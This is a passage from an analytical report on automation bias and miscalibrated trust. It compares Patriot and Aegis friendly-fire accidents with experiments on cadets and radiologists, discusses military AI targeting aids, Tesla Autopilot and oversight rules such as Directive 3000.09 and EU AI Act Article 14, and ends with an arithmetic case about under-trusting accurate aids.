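| Estimated rate when the AI advice was wrong, adjusted for differences between the groups | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Trials counted as rejecting correct AI advice | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The third row better measures how often wrong advice misled people, because it excludes trials in which the AI was right. By either measure, cadets were misled less than half as often as the public. The uncertainty ranges for the adjusted rates, about 4% to 12% for cadets and 15% to 21% for the public, do not overlap.

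Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and exposure to AI made the cadets more careful, but write that they "cannot definitively prove" it. West Point selects its students, so the cadets were not a randomly assigned group, and they were also much better at recognizing the aircraft. The public survey covered nine countries and took place in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot. Kahn and colleagues argue that none of this undermines the comparison, because the task does not depend on knowing about technology.

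The study's own statistics give some reason to doubt that lessons about AI explain the gap. The cadets were still less likely to be misled after the analysis adjusted for AI background, practice scores, age, sex and attitudes to AI, and AI background itself had no clear effect. Other traits of the cadets, such as discipline, motivation or a habit of checking, may matter more.

The cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as well tested as when it was described as still in testing (8.5% against 4.6%). The paper treats this as a sign of good calibration. But the description was a poor guide in this experiment, because the experimenters had randomized the accuracy of the advice separately, though relying more on a well-tested adviser would be sensible in real life. Patriot crews before 2003 also trusted their system because they were told it had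 passed its tests.

The last row of the table is harder to trust. According to the paper, it covers only trials in which the AI disagreed with a person's first answer. But 236 cadets had five easy rounds each, with AI advice in four rounds out of nine, so there should be about 524 easy trials with AI advice, whether or not the AI disagreed. The paper's count is 516, almost the same. It therefore seems to include people who had already given the right answer and had no reason to change it. If so, the experiment does not show that cadets and the public were equally averse to algorithms. The cadets would still have an advantage when the advice was wrong, because they were right more often at first and so had more correct answers that wrong advice could change.

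Horowitz and Kahn assumed that ordinary adults could stand in for people who identify aircraft as part of their job. The cadets' results suggest otherwise, though cadets are not a trained crew either. Neither experiment tested errors of omission.

### Doctors and wrong advice

Medicine provides better evidence about working professionals. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms for signs of cancer. The radiologists saw suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product, but the researchers had chosen them. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct to build trust, then made 12 of the next 40 wrong.

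| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped a good deal, but even the most experienced group got more than half of the misleading cases wrong. The table compares right and wrong suggestions, so it does not show how the radiologists would have done without any. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, partly addresses this by describing a study of 223 health professionals. Correct AI advice helped them greatly, and wrong advice made them less accurate than they were with no advice.

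The ten correct suggestions at the start may have built trust much as Patriot's apparent success against Scuds did in the Army. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera that supports this comparison. People made more automation bias errors with an aid that was consistently very accurate than with one whose accuracy varied.

Experience does not protect people from automation failures in every field. Jovchevski and colleagues point out that in the 1998 cockpit study, experienced pilots were more likely than inexperienced ones to miss problems that the automation failed to report. An experienced radiologist has learned to read the image itself, while a pilot's experience may consist largely of flights on which the automation worked. A Patriot operator's years of watching quiet screens seem more like the pilot's experience.

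Doctors can also underuse good advice. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians worked through written cases. Those with a language model scored 76% for their reasoning and those without it scored 74%, a difference that could be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it. Physicians with the model may have dismissed its advice or failed to ask it useful questions, but it is impossible to tell which from the scores.

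#### Explanations and AI training

*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that machine explanations do not reliably reduce automation bias and sometimes make people trust wrong advice more. Explanations are meant to help a doctor spot bad reasoning, but a fluent one can persuade even when it is wrong. People also defer more when advice is harder to check, so an explanation probably helps most when it points to something they can quickly verify.

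The Navy's TADMUS display listed evidence against the current assessment as well as for it. None of the medical studies described here tested a list like that.

Training in how AI works looks more promising, but the evidence is thin. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites recent work suggesting that doctors gain more from language models when they also get such training. However, doctors could score higher on average just by accepting more good advice, without getting better at rejecting bad advice. BrainFacts' *Why AI Can Push You to Make the Wrong Decision at Work* reports that earlier attempts to reduce automation bias had limited or mixed success.

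### What this means for the Army-Navy comparison

| Feature | What the experiments add | Effect on the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of faults | People chose well when they could see how reliable each source was | Supports it |
| Training for judgment | Explaining automation bias reduced one kind of error; practice with failures reduced complacency | Partly supports it |
| A larger team | A second person watching the same display made no clear difference | Contradicts the simple version |
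| Warnings and orders to check | Neither an order nor an on-screen reminder had a clear effect | Contradicts it |
| Who answers for the result | Accountability helped students but had no clear effect on pilots | Mixed |
| Experience | It partly protected radiologists, but experienced pilots missed more | Mixed |
| Default mode, who writes the machine's rules, self-defense rules, challenge across ranks, crew turnover | None of these experiments varied them | Untested |

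In their 2024 comparison of the services, Kahn and colleagues attributed the Navy's skepticism partly to its larger identification team and its written warnings about IFF. The crew experiment weakens both explanations. If an order to check every instruction barely changed what students did a few minutes later, a passage in a manual is unlikely to have had much effect on a sailor who read it months before.

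The result for team size is less damaging because Skitka's pairs shared one display. Aegis sailors watch different sensors, so they are more likely to make different mistakes. None of these experiments divided the information that way or tested whether a junior person would contradict a captain, which was reportedly the harder part on Gettysburg.

The largest gap in the experimental evidence is the effect of the default mode, because the Army's preference for automatic engagement is central to the argument that its institutions caused over-trust. Kahn and colleagues, in the West Point paper, note that procedures telling soldiers to trust an algorithm too much would be a failure of the organization rather than of the operator, and suggest studying this with teams in a laboratory. Researchers could randomly assign trained crews to automatic or semi-automatic mode and show both groups the same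 mix of missiles and mislabeled friendly aircraft. They would need to count both the missiles that got through and the friendly aircraft shot down, because counting only the aircraft would give a perfect score to a crew that never fired.

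## Do the findings transfer to organizations that deploy AI decision aids?

An AI decision aid is software that uses machine learning to classify, rank or recommend, and leaves the formal decision to a person. Patriot in semi-automatic mode did a similar job with older software. Two lessons from Patriot and Aegis, telling users about faults and testing safety measures for new dangers, apply to AI aids almost unchanged. The lessons about defaults, training and challenge need adapting. Keeping crews stable helps much less when the software keeps changing.

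### Three systems in use

#### Maven

The Maven Smart System grew out of a project the Pentagon launched in 2017 to search drone video for objects of interest. The system combines image recognition with other data to find possible targets. It shows these to people, who decide what to do with them, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that wants Congress to regulate military AI.

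Kahn and colleagues write in their West Point paper that, before 2026, 20 people using Maven in the Army's 18th Airborne Corps matched a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. In the 2026 war with Iran, Maven reportedly got information to senior commanders for decision in minutes instead of hours or days. American forces struck 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, partly because of AI, according to a Washington Post report quoted in Georgia Tech's *US Military Leans Into AI for Attack on Iran* (2026).

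By a rough calculation, 2,000 people sharing 1,000 targets over 24 hours could spend 48 hours of work on each target, while 20 people could spend 29 minutes. The figures come from different operations, nobody works 24 hours straight, and planners had probably prepared many of the Iranian targets before the war. Even so, the time automation saves goes into checking only if commanders don't use that time to strike more targets.

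Little is public about how Maven's users train. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave defense and intelligence chiefs 120 days from June 5 to set up a curriculum on using AI systems and understanding their limitations. It also directed agencies to speed up adoption and remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment".

The public claims about over-reliance on Maven are warnings and allegations, not official findings. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that witnesses told Congress in September that human approval may not be enough to ensure control. ARI writes that AI-assisted operations against Iran have produced documented targeting errors, and cites a letter in which senators asked about the bombing of a school. None of this establishes that the software caused a particular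 error or that someone trusted it too much, since old intelligence or an analyst's mistake can also lead to a wrong target.

*Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, found no evidence that early use of Maven in Somalia reduced civilian harm, and reports that harm increased. This gives some reason to doubt the claim that AI makes strikes more precise, but harm could also have risen because there were more strikes or because commanders approved them under looser rules.

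#### Lavender

Israel's military has used a decision aid called Lavender to help identify suspected combatants in Gaza. Early reports alleged that operators had only seconds to decide on each strike. Kahn and colleagues think that claim was probably wrong, and that the way Israel used Lavender reflected the confidence levels its commanders were willing to accept.

If they are right, the most important human decision was setting the software's confidence threshold, well before any single strike. Patriot's identification criteria worked similarly. An inquiry limited to the person approving each target would miss the person who set the threshold.

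#### Tesla's Autopilot

The clearest official finding on over-reliance concerns Tesla's Autopilot, which steers and controls a car's speed while the driver watches the road. Autopilot acts unless the driver intervenes, so it is not strictly a decision aid and is more like Patriot's automatic mode than Maven.

A driver using Tesla's Autopilot sees what the car is doing and may have only seconds to take over. Drivers need no extra exam or certificate, even when a software update changes how the system behaves. According to the 2024 study by Kahn and colleagues, the U.S. National Highway Traffic Safety Administration examined nearly 1,000 crashes and found at least 13 fatal ones in which foreseeable driver misuse apparently played a role. The agency also concluded that Autopilot's design was "not sufficient to maintain drivers' engagement".

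Even people who knew Autopilot well could become inattentive while using it. In 2016, shortly before the first fatal American crash involving Autopilot, Tesla's president wrote that he had become so comfortable with it that he missed exits while absorbed in emails and calls.

### How AI aids differ from Patriot and Aegis

The table compares the systems on the points that matter most for transfer. Its entries on when errors become visible are judgments.

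| | Patriot and Aegis | Maven | Autopilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| How the software decides | Written rules and set criteria | Largely models trained on data | Largely models trained on data |
| Updates | New versions that go through military testing | Policy favors rapid adoption of new models | Tesla can send them to cars remotely |
| When an error becomes visible | Usually within hours, if the crew shoots down the wrong aircraft | Perhaps days later, or never | At once in a crash, otherwise often never |
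| Time to decide | Seconds to minutes | Minutes or longer | Often seconds |
| Users | Two at a Patriot battery's consoles, about eleven in an Aegis air defense team | Staff and commanders at several headquarters | Drivers of millions of cars |
| Who answers for the outcome | The crew and its commanders | Commanders | Mostly the driver |

ARI thinks the first difference is fundamental. Patriot and Aegis follow if-then rules, so engineers can later trace why the system labeled a track as it did. A trained model learns patterns from data, and often nobody can explain exactly why it gave a particular answer. It can also fail without warning in unfamiliar surroundings. A model trained on overhead pictures of Houston may do badly on pictures of Germany or Russia, where the landscape looks different.

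Whether a decision aid uses written rules or a trained model matters a great deal to the people who build and test it, but less to the operator. Patriot's rules were traceable in principle, but the crew that shot down the Tornado did not know that the criteria for classifying a target as a missile were too broad for Iraq, and they could not have studied the code in the time they had. With either kind of system, the operator sees a label and has to know when it tends to be wrong. After an error, engineers can narrow a written rule and predict most of the effects, while retraining a model to remove one error may introduce others.

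Frequent updates can replace an AI aid before its users have checked it enough to know how reliable it is, a problem Patriot crews had only occasionally. Suppose a team checks 50 outputs a week and finds no errors. It needs about 300 correct outputs in a row to be 95% confident that fewer than one in 100 is wrong, because an aid with a 1% error rate would have about a 5% chance (0.99^300) of producing that many. That takes six weeks. If the supplier changes the model every month, the team can never reach that confidence by its own checks, and any trust it has built up is based partly on a version it no longer uses.

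Slow or missing feedback makes excessive trust in a decision aid worse. A crew that shoots down a friendly jet usually finds out the same day, but an analyst who approves a strike on the wrong building may never find out, particularly if nobody visits the site. The analyst's record then looks perfect because the errors aren't counted, and confidence in the aid grows.

Having many users could help expose faults, because more people will run into each one. But matching answers could also mislead those users, as the matching reports did before the F/A-18C shootdown. Ten headquarters that use the same model can all get the same wrong answer from it.

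The only difference that clearly favors AI planning aids is that their users have more time to decide. A staff with half an hour can check a second source, which the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado could hardly do. Lessons about questioning the machine may therefore work better in a headquarters than in a Patriot shelter, provided that commanders let the staff keep that time.

### Which lessons carry over?

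#### Lessons that transfer directly

Telling users about faults was the best-supported lesson from the shootdowns, and it holds just as well for machine learning systems. It matters more when nobody can list a system's faults in advance, because users will discover many of them.

The British Post Office scandal shows how much harm misplaced trust in software can do in a civilian organization, although the faulty accounting software in that case did not use AI. People were more willing to believe that hundreds of sub-postmasters, who ran local branches, were thieves than that the software was wrong. According to the 2024 study by Kahn and colleagues, 736 sub-postmasters were wrongfully prosecuted.

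If money is missing at one branch, the manager might well be dishonest. Shortfalls at hundreds of branches are much better evidence of a software fault, but only someone who compares the cases can see that. Users also have little reason to report a fault if the organization may treat the report as a confession.

The U.S. Senate Armed Services Committee's draft of the 2027 defense bill would create a repository, similar to a shared fault log, for data on system failures, unintended behavior and near misses, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The repository would address the kind of failure that occurred in 2003, when the Army did not pass on what its units in Jordan had learned about false tracks.

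A repository in Washington, however, would not have solved the problem on USS Gettysburg, where sailors had recorded their IFF failures in a logbook and the next watch still did not know about them. An organization that deploys an AI aid needs to show known faults to the person using it, preferably next to the doubtful output.

The other lesson that transfers directly is to check whether a safety measure creates a new danger. Putting Patriot's launchers in standby for safety made an ordinary order lethal. Tesla responded to the crash investigation in December 2023 by recalling two million cars and sending them a software update with more prominent alerts and extra checks. The update had a milder problem, which was that users could ignore some of the new features. Four months later the regulator began investigating whether the update worked.

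Adding a human approver can also backfire. An analyst may check less carefully because a commander will look at the target later, and the commander may assume the analyst has already checked it. Before relying on a second approver, an organization could put known errors into the queue during an exercise and count how many get through.

#### Lessons that need changing

Crews and commanders should still question default settings, but the important ones may be harder to notice in AI decision aids. Patriot had a setting that determined whether it would fire by itself. An aid like Maven or Lavender has settings for how confident the software must be before it shows a target, how it orders the targets, and whether it shows evidence against a match. Even if a commander requires a person to approve every strike, whoever chose those settings may still make most of the choice.

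ARI instead wants Congress to set a default of at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous system uses lethal force, with waivers for commanders and an exemption for time-critical defenses. The exemption would probably cover Patriot and Aegis in many of the situations they were built for. Even without the exemption, five seconds would have done little to protect the Tornado, because extra time helps only if people have something to check, and the Patriot crew had no evidence that the aircraft was friendly.

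Training on hard cases also remains sensible, but no trainer can write a complete set of them for a learned model. After an update, some old cases may stop being hard, and new ones appear. An organization would have to keep collecting real errors and test its staff on them after each major change. The White House's curriculum could teach people what AI can and can't do in general, but a targeting analyst also needs to know the current version's specific weaknesses, for instance that it confuses two kinds of truck when the ground is wet.

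The 2024 study by Kahn and colleagues recommends qualification standards that test whether users understand the system. That is reasonable, but the Patriot and Gettysburg crews were also certified. A standard for AI aids would have to include cases where users should reject the output.

Rewarding people for raising objections requires the largest change of these three. On Gettysburg, people reportedly recognized the jet but did not get through to the captain. In a targeting staff, the obstacle is more likely to be pressure to work quickly. An analyst who questions one recommendation in 20 will clear fewer targets than a colleague who accepts them all, and may look less competent if commanders measure output. Commanders could count well-founded objections as part of good work and periodically check whether the fastest analysts also approve the most mistaken recommendations.

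ARI notes that the defense secretary has called for AI adoption at "wartime speed". A service could field software quickly without approving targets quickly, but an organization that praises speed at every level may unintentionally teach the quick trust that investigators criticized in Patriot crews.

#### Why stable crews help less

The argument for keeping Patriot crews together is that operators need years to learn how the system behaves. This argument holds only if the system's behavior changes little from year to year. Under NSPM-11, agencies must rapidly bring in new models from several suppliers, so even an analyst with years of experience may have used the current model for only a few weeks.

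Experience with one system can even mislead people about the next. The 2024 study by Kahn and colleagues cites research in which drivers who had first used a more capable automated system carried their trust over to other, possibly less capable systems. An experienced analyst might do the same after their organization changes suppliers.

The lesson about keeping crews together does not apply to Autopilot, because its users are private drivers who have no crew. In a headquarters, keeping the same software version throughout an operation, and keeping the team that tests and monitors it together, would probably do more for calibrated trust than keeping the same analysts at their desks. Stable teams still have some value because they help people learn whose objections to take seriously.

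### What the rules require

#### Directive 3000.09

The main American policy on autonomous weapons is the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It requires that such weapons let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", a phrase the Arms Control Association says has lacked a clear definition.

The January 2023 version was the latest listed in the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. In June 2026, NSPM-11 ordered an update within 90 days and yearly reviews after that. The update was due by September 3, so a newer version may have replaced the provisions described here.

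Several of those provisions would address failures in the Patriot and Aegis accidents:

| What the 2023 directive requires | Failure it might have prevented |
|---|---|
| A display that makes clear which actions the system will take and which the operator must take | The order that unintentionally fired a Patriot at the F/A-18C |
| Clear feedback on the system's status | The Gettysburg watch's belief that IFF was working |
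| Monitoring for changes in the surroundings that call for new tests | Missile criteria too broad for Iraq in 2003 |
| Training in what the system can and can't do under realistic conditions | Patriot crews' drills before 2003 |

These are good requirements, but the USS Gettysburg fired on friendly jets almost two years after the directive took effect. The directive mainly governs how the Pentagon develops, tests and fields weapons, and it cannot ensure that one watch team tells the next about a fault.

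Autonomous weapons normally need approval from senior officials before development and again before fielding. One gap in the directive is its exemption for supervised systems that defend bases or crewed ships against sudden or very large attacks, which is much of what Patriot and Aegis do. The military has reason to trust such systems after decades of use, but the exemption means that the type of weapon with the best-documented accidents can be developed and fielded without the most demanding review.

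The second gap matters more for AI aids. The directive applies only to weapon systems, so it may not cover a program that only recommends targets. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that software that combines sensor data and selects targets should itself count as a weapon system. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, favors updating the definitions and warns that people cannot agree on what an autonomous weapon is.

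U.S. Senator Gallego (2026) asked the defense secretary in a letter how the updated directive would prevent friendly fire that results from the recommendations of AI decision-support systems. That was the right question, because a wrong recommendation can kill people even if a human approves it.

The Senate committee's bill would go further than the directive by writing the human judgment requirement into law and making the Pentagon keep records of the data and logic behind target selection. Such records would help investigators; those who examined the F/A-18C shootdown had no recordings from the battalion responsible. By mid-October, the full House had passed its version of the defense bill, while the Senate version had passed only in committee (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*).

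The bill would also require the Pentagon's test office, which found Patriot training inadequate in 2013, to ensure that these systems work in realistic conditions. The Arms Control Association reports that the Pentagon's budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds, which would make it hard to retest models that change often.

#### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act addresses over-trust more directly. Article 14 covers high-risk AI systems, a category that includes many uses in medicine, hiring and policing. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, which the article names explicitly.

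A hospital that only added a slide about automation bias to its training could expect a partial benefit at best, as in the cockpit experiments. Another part of the Act requires organizations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Awareness is of little use to someone who cannot stop the process, so this requirement is closer to what the Patriot and Aegis cases suggest.

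Article 14 also has a stricter rule for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical traits. In most cases, nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. Separate confirmation is important because two students watching the same cockpit display did no better than one.

Under the Act's original timetable, most of these duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the European Commission proposed in late 2025 to postpone them. The Act does not cover AI used exclusively for military purposes, so Article 14 does not apply to a targeting aid used only by the military. Such an aid can also fall outside Directive 3000.09 because it is not a weapon.

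A separate international statement, the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, does cover military aids. Nearly 60 countries had endorsed it by October 2024, according to the West Point paper by Kahn and colleagues. The declaration urges states to train the people who use or approve military AI well enough to reduce the risk of automation bias, but it is not legally binding.

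### What if people trust AI too little?

These rules and lessons assume that over-trust is the main danger. The strongest reason to doubt that they transfer is that AI keeps improving. If an aid is right far more often than the person checking it, correcting it is more likely to do harm.

Kahn and colleagues argue in the West Point paper that rejecting good advice can be as harmful as accepting bad advice. They also cite research showing that people blame harmful inaction less than harmful action, so over-trust may get more attention than it deserves. Their main example, the Vincennes shootdown, is weak because Aegis had not identified the aircraft as an airliner. The general argument doesn't depend on that case, however, and simple arithmetic supports it.

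Let a be the share of an aid's recommendations that are right. Suppose that reviewers catch a share c of the wrong ones and mistakenly reject a share o of the right ones. Reviewing reduces the total number of errors only if:

c × (1 − a) > o × a

The table assumes that reviewers catch half of the errors and reject 2% of the correct recommendations. Both figures are invented.

| Share of recommendations that are right | Errors caught per 1,000 | Correct ones rejected per 1,000 | How much worse a missed error must be for review to be worthwhile |
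|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 50 | 18 | It can be less serious |
| 99% | 5 | 20 | 4 times as bad |
| 99.9% | 0.5 | 20 | 40 times as bad |

The same reviewers, working just as carefully, now make the results worse instead of better. In a hospital where the aid flags patients for urgent treatment, those 20 rejections could leave 20 people waiting too long. Telling staff to be more skeptical would probably increase that number.

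The last column also contains part of the reply, because errors are not equally serious. Rejecting a correct target may mean that a commander looks at it again an hour later, while accepting a wrong one may mean bombing a school. It is easy to believe that the second error is 40 times as bad as the first, so review remains worthwhile even when the aid is right 999 times in 1,000. At that accuracy, review is probably not worthwhile if the aid is sorting supply requests.

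The accuracy figure must also apply to current conditions. An aid that scored 99.9% in tests may do much worse in a new country, after an update, or against an enemy who is trying to fool it. ARI warns that opponents will feed such systems misleading data. More capable models may resist this better, but opponents have good reason to look for the cases they still get wrong, so average accuracy in peacetime tests can overstate the aid's reliability in war.

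Reviewers may also do worse than the table assumes as the AI becomes more accurate. Someone who checks 30 recommendations a day would see about three errors a day if the AI were 90% accurate, but only about one a month if it were 99.9% accurate. Hawley thinks people are very poor at watching for errors that rare. More capable AI can therefore make over-trust more common and each case of under-trust more harmful.

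For both problems, selective checking works better than general skepticism, which leads people to catch more errors but also to reject more good recommendations. Reviewers could focus on irreversible decisions, unfamiliar surroundings and the types of case in which the current version is known to fail, and accept other recommendations with occasional spot checks.

To find the right balance, an organization would have to record which recommendations its people rejected and which of those turned out to be right. The Senate committee's repository would supply only part of this record because it would collect failures and near misses, and a correct recommendation that someone rejected would not normally count as either.
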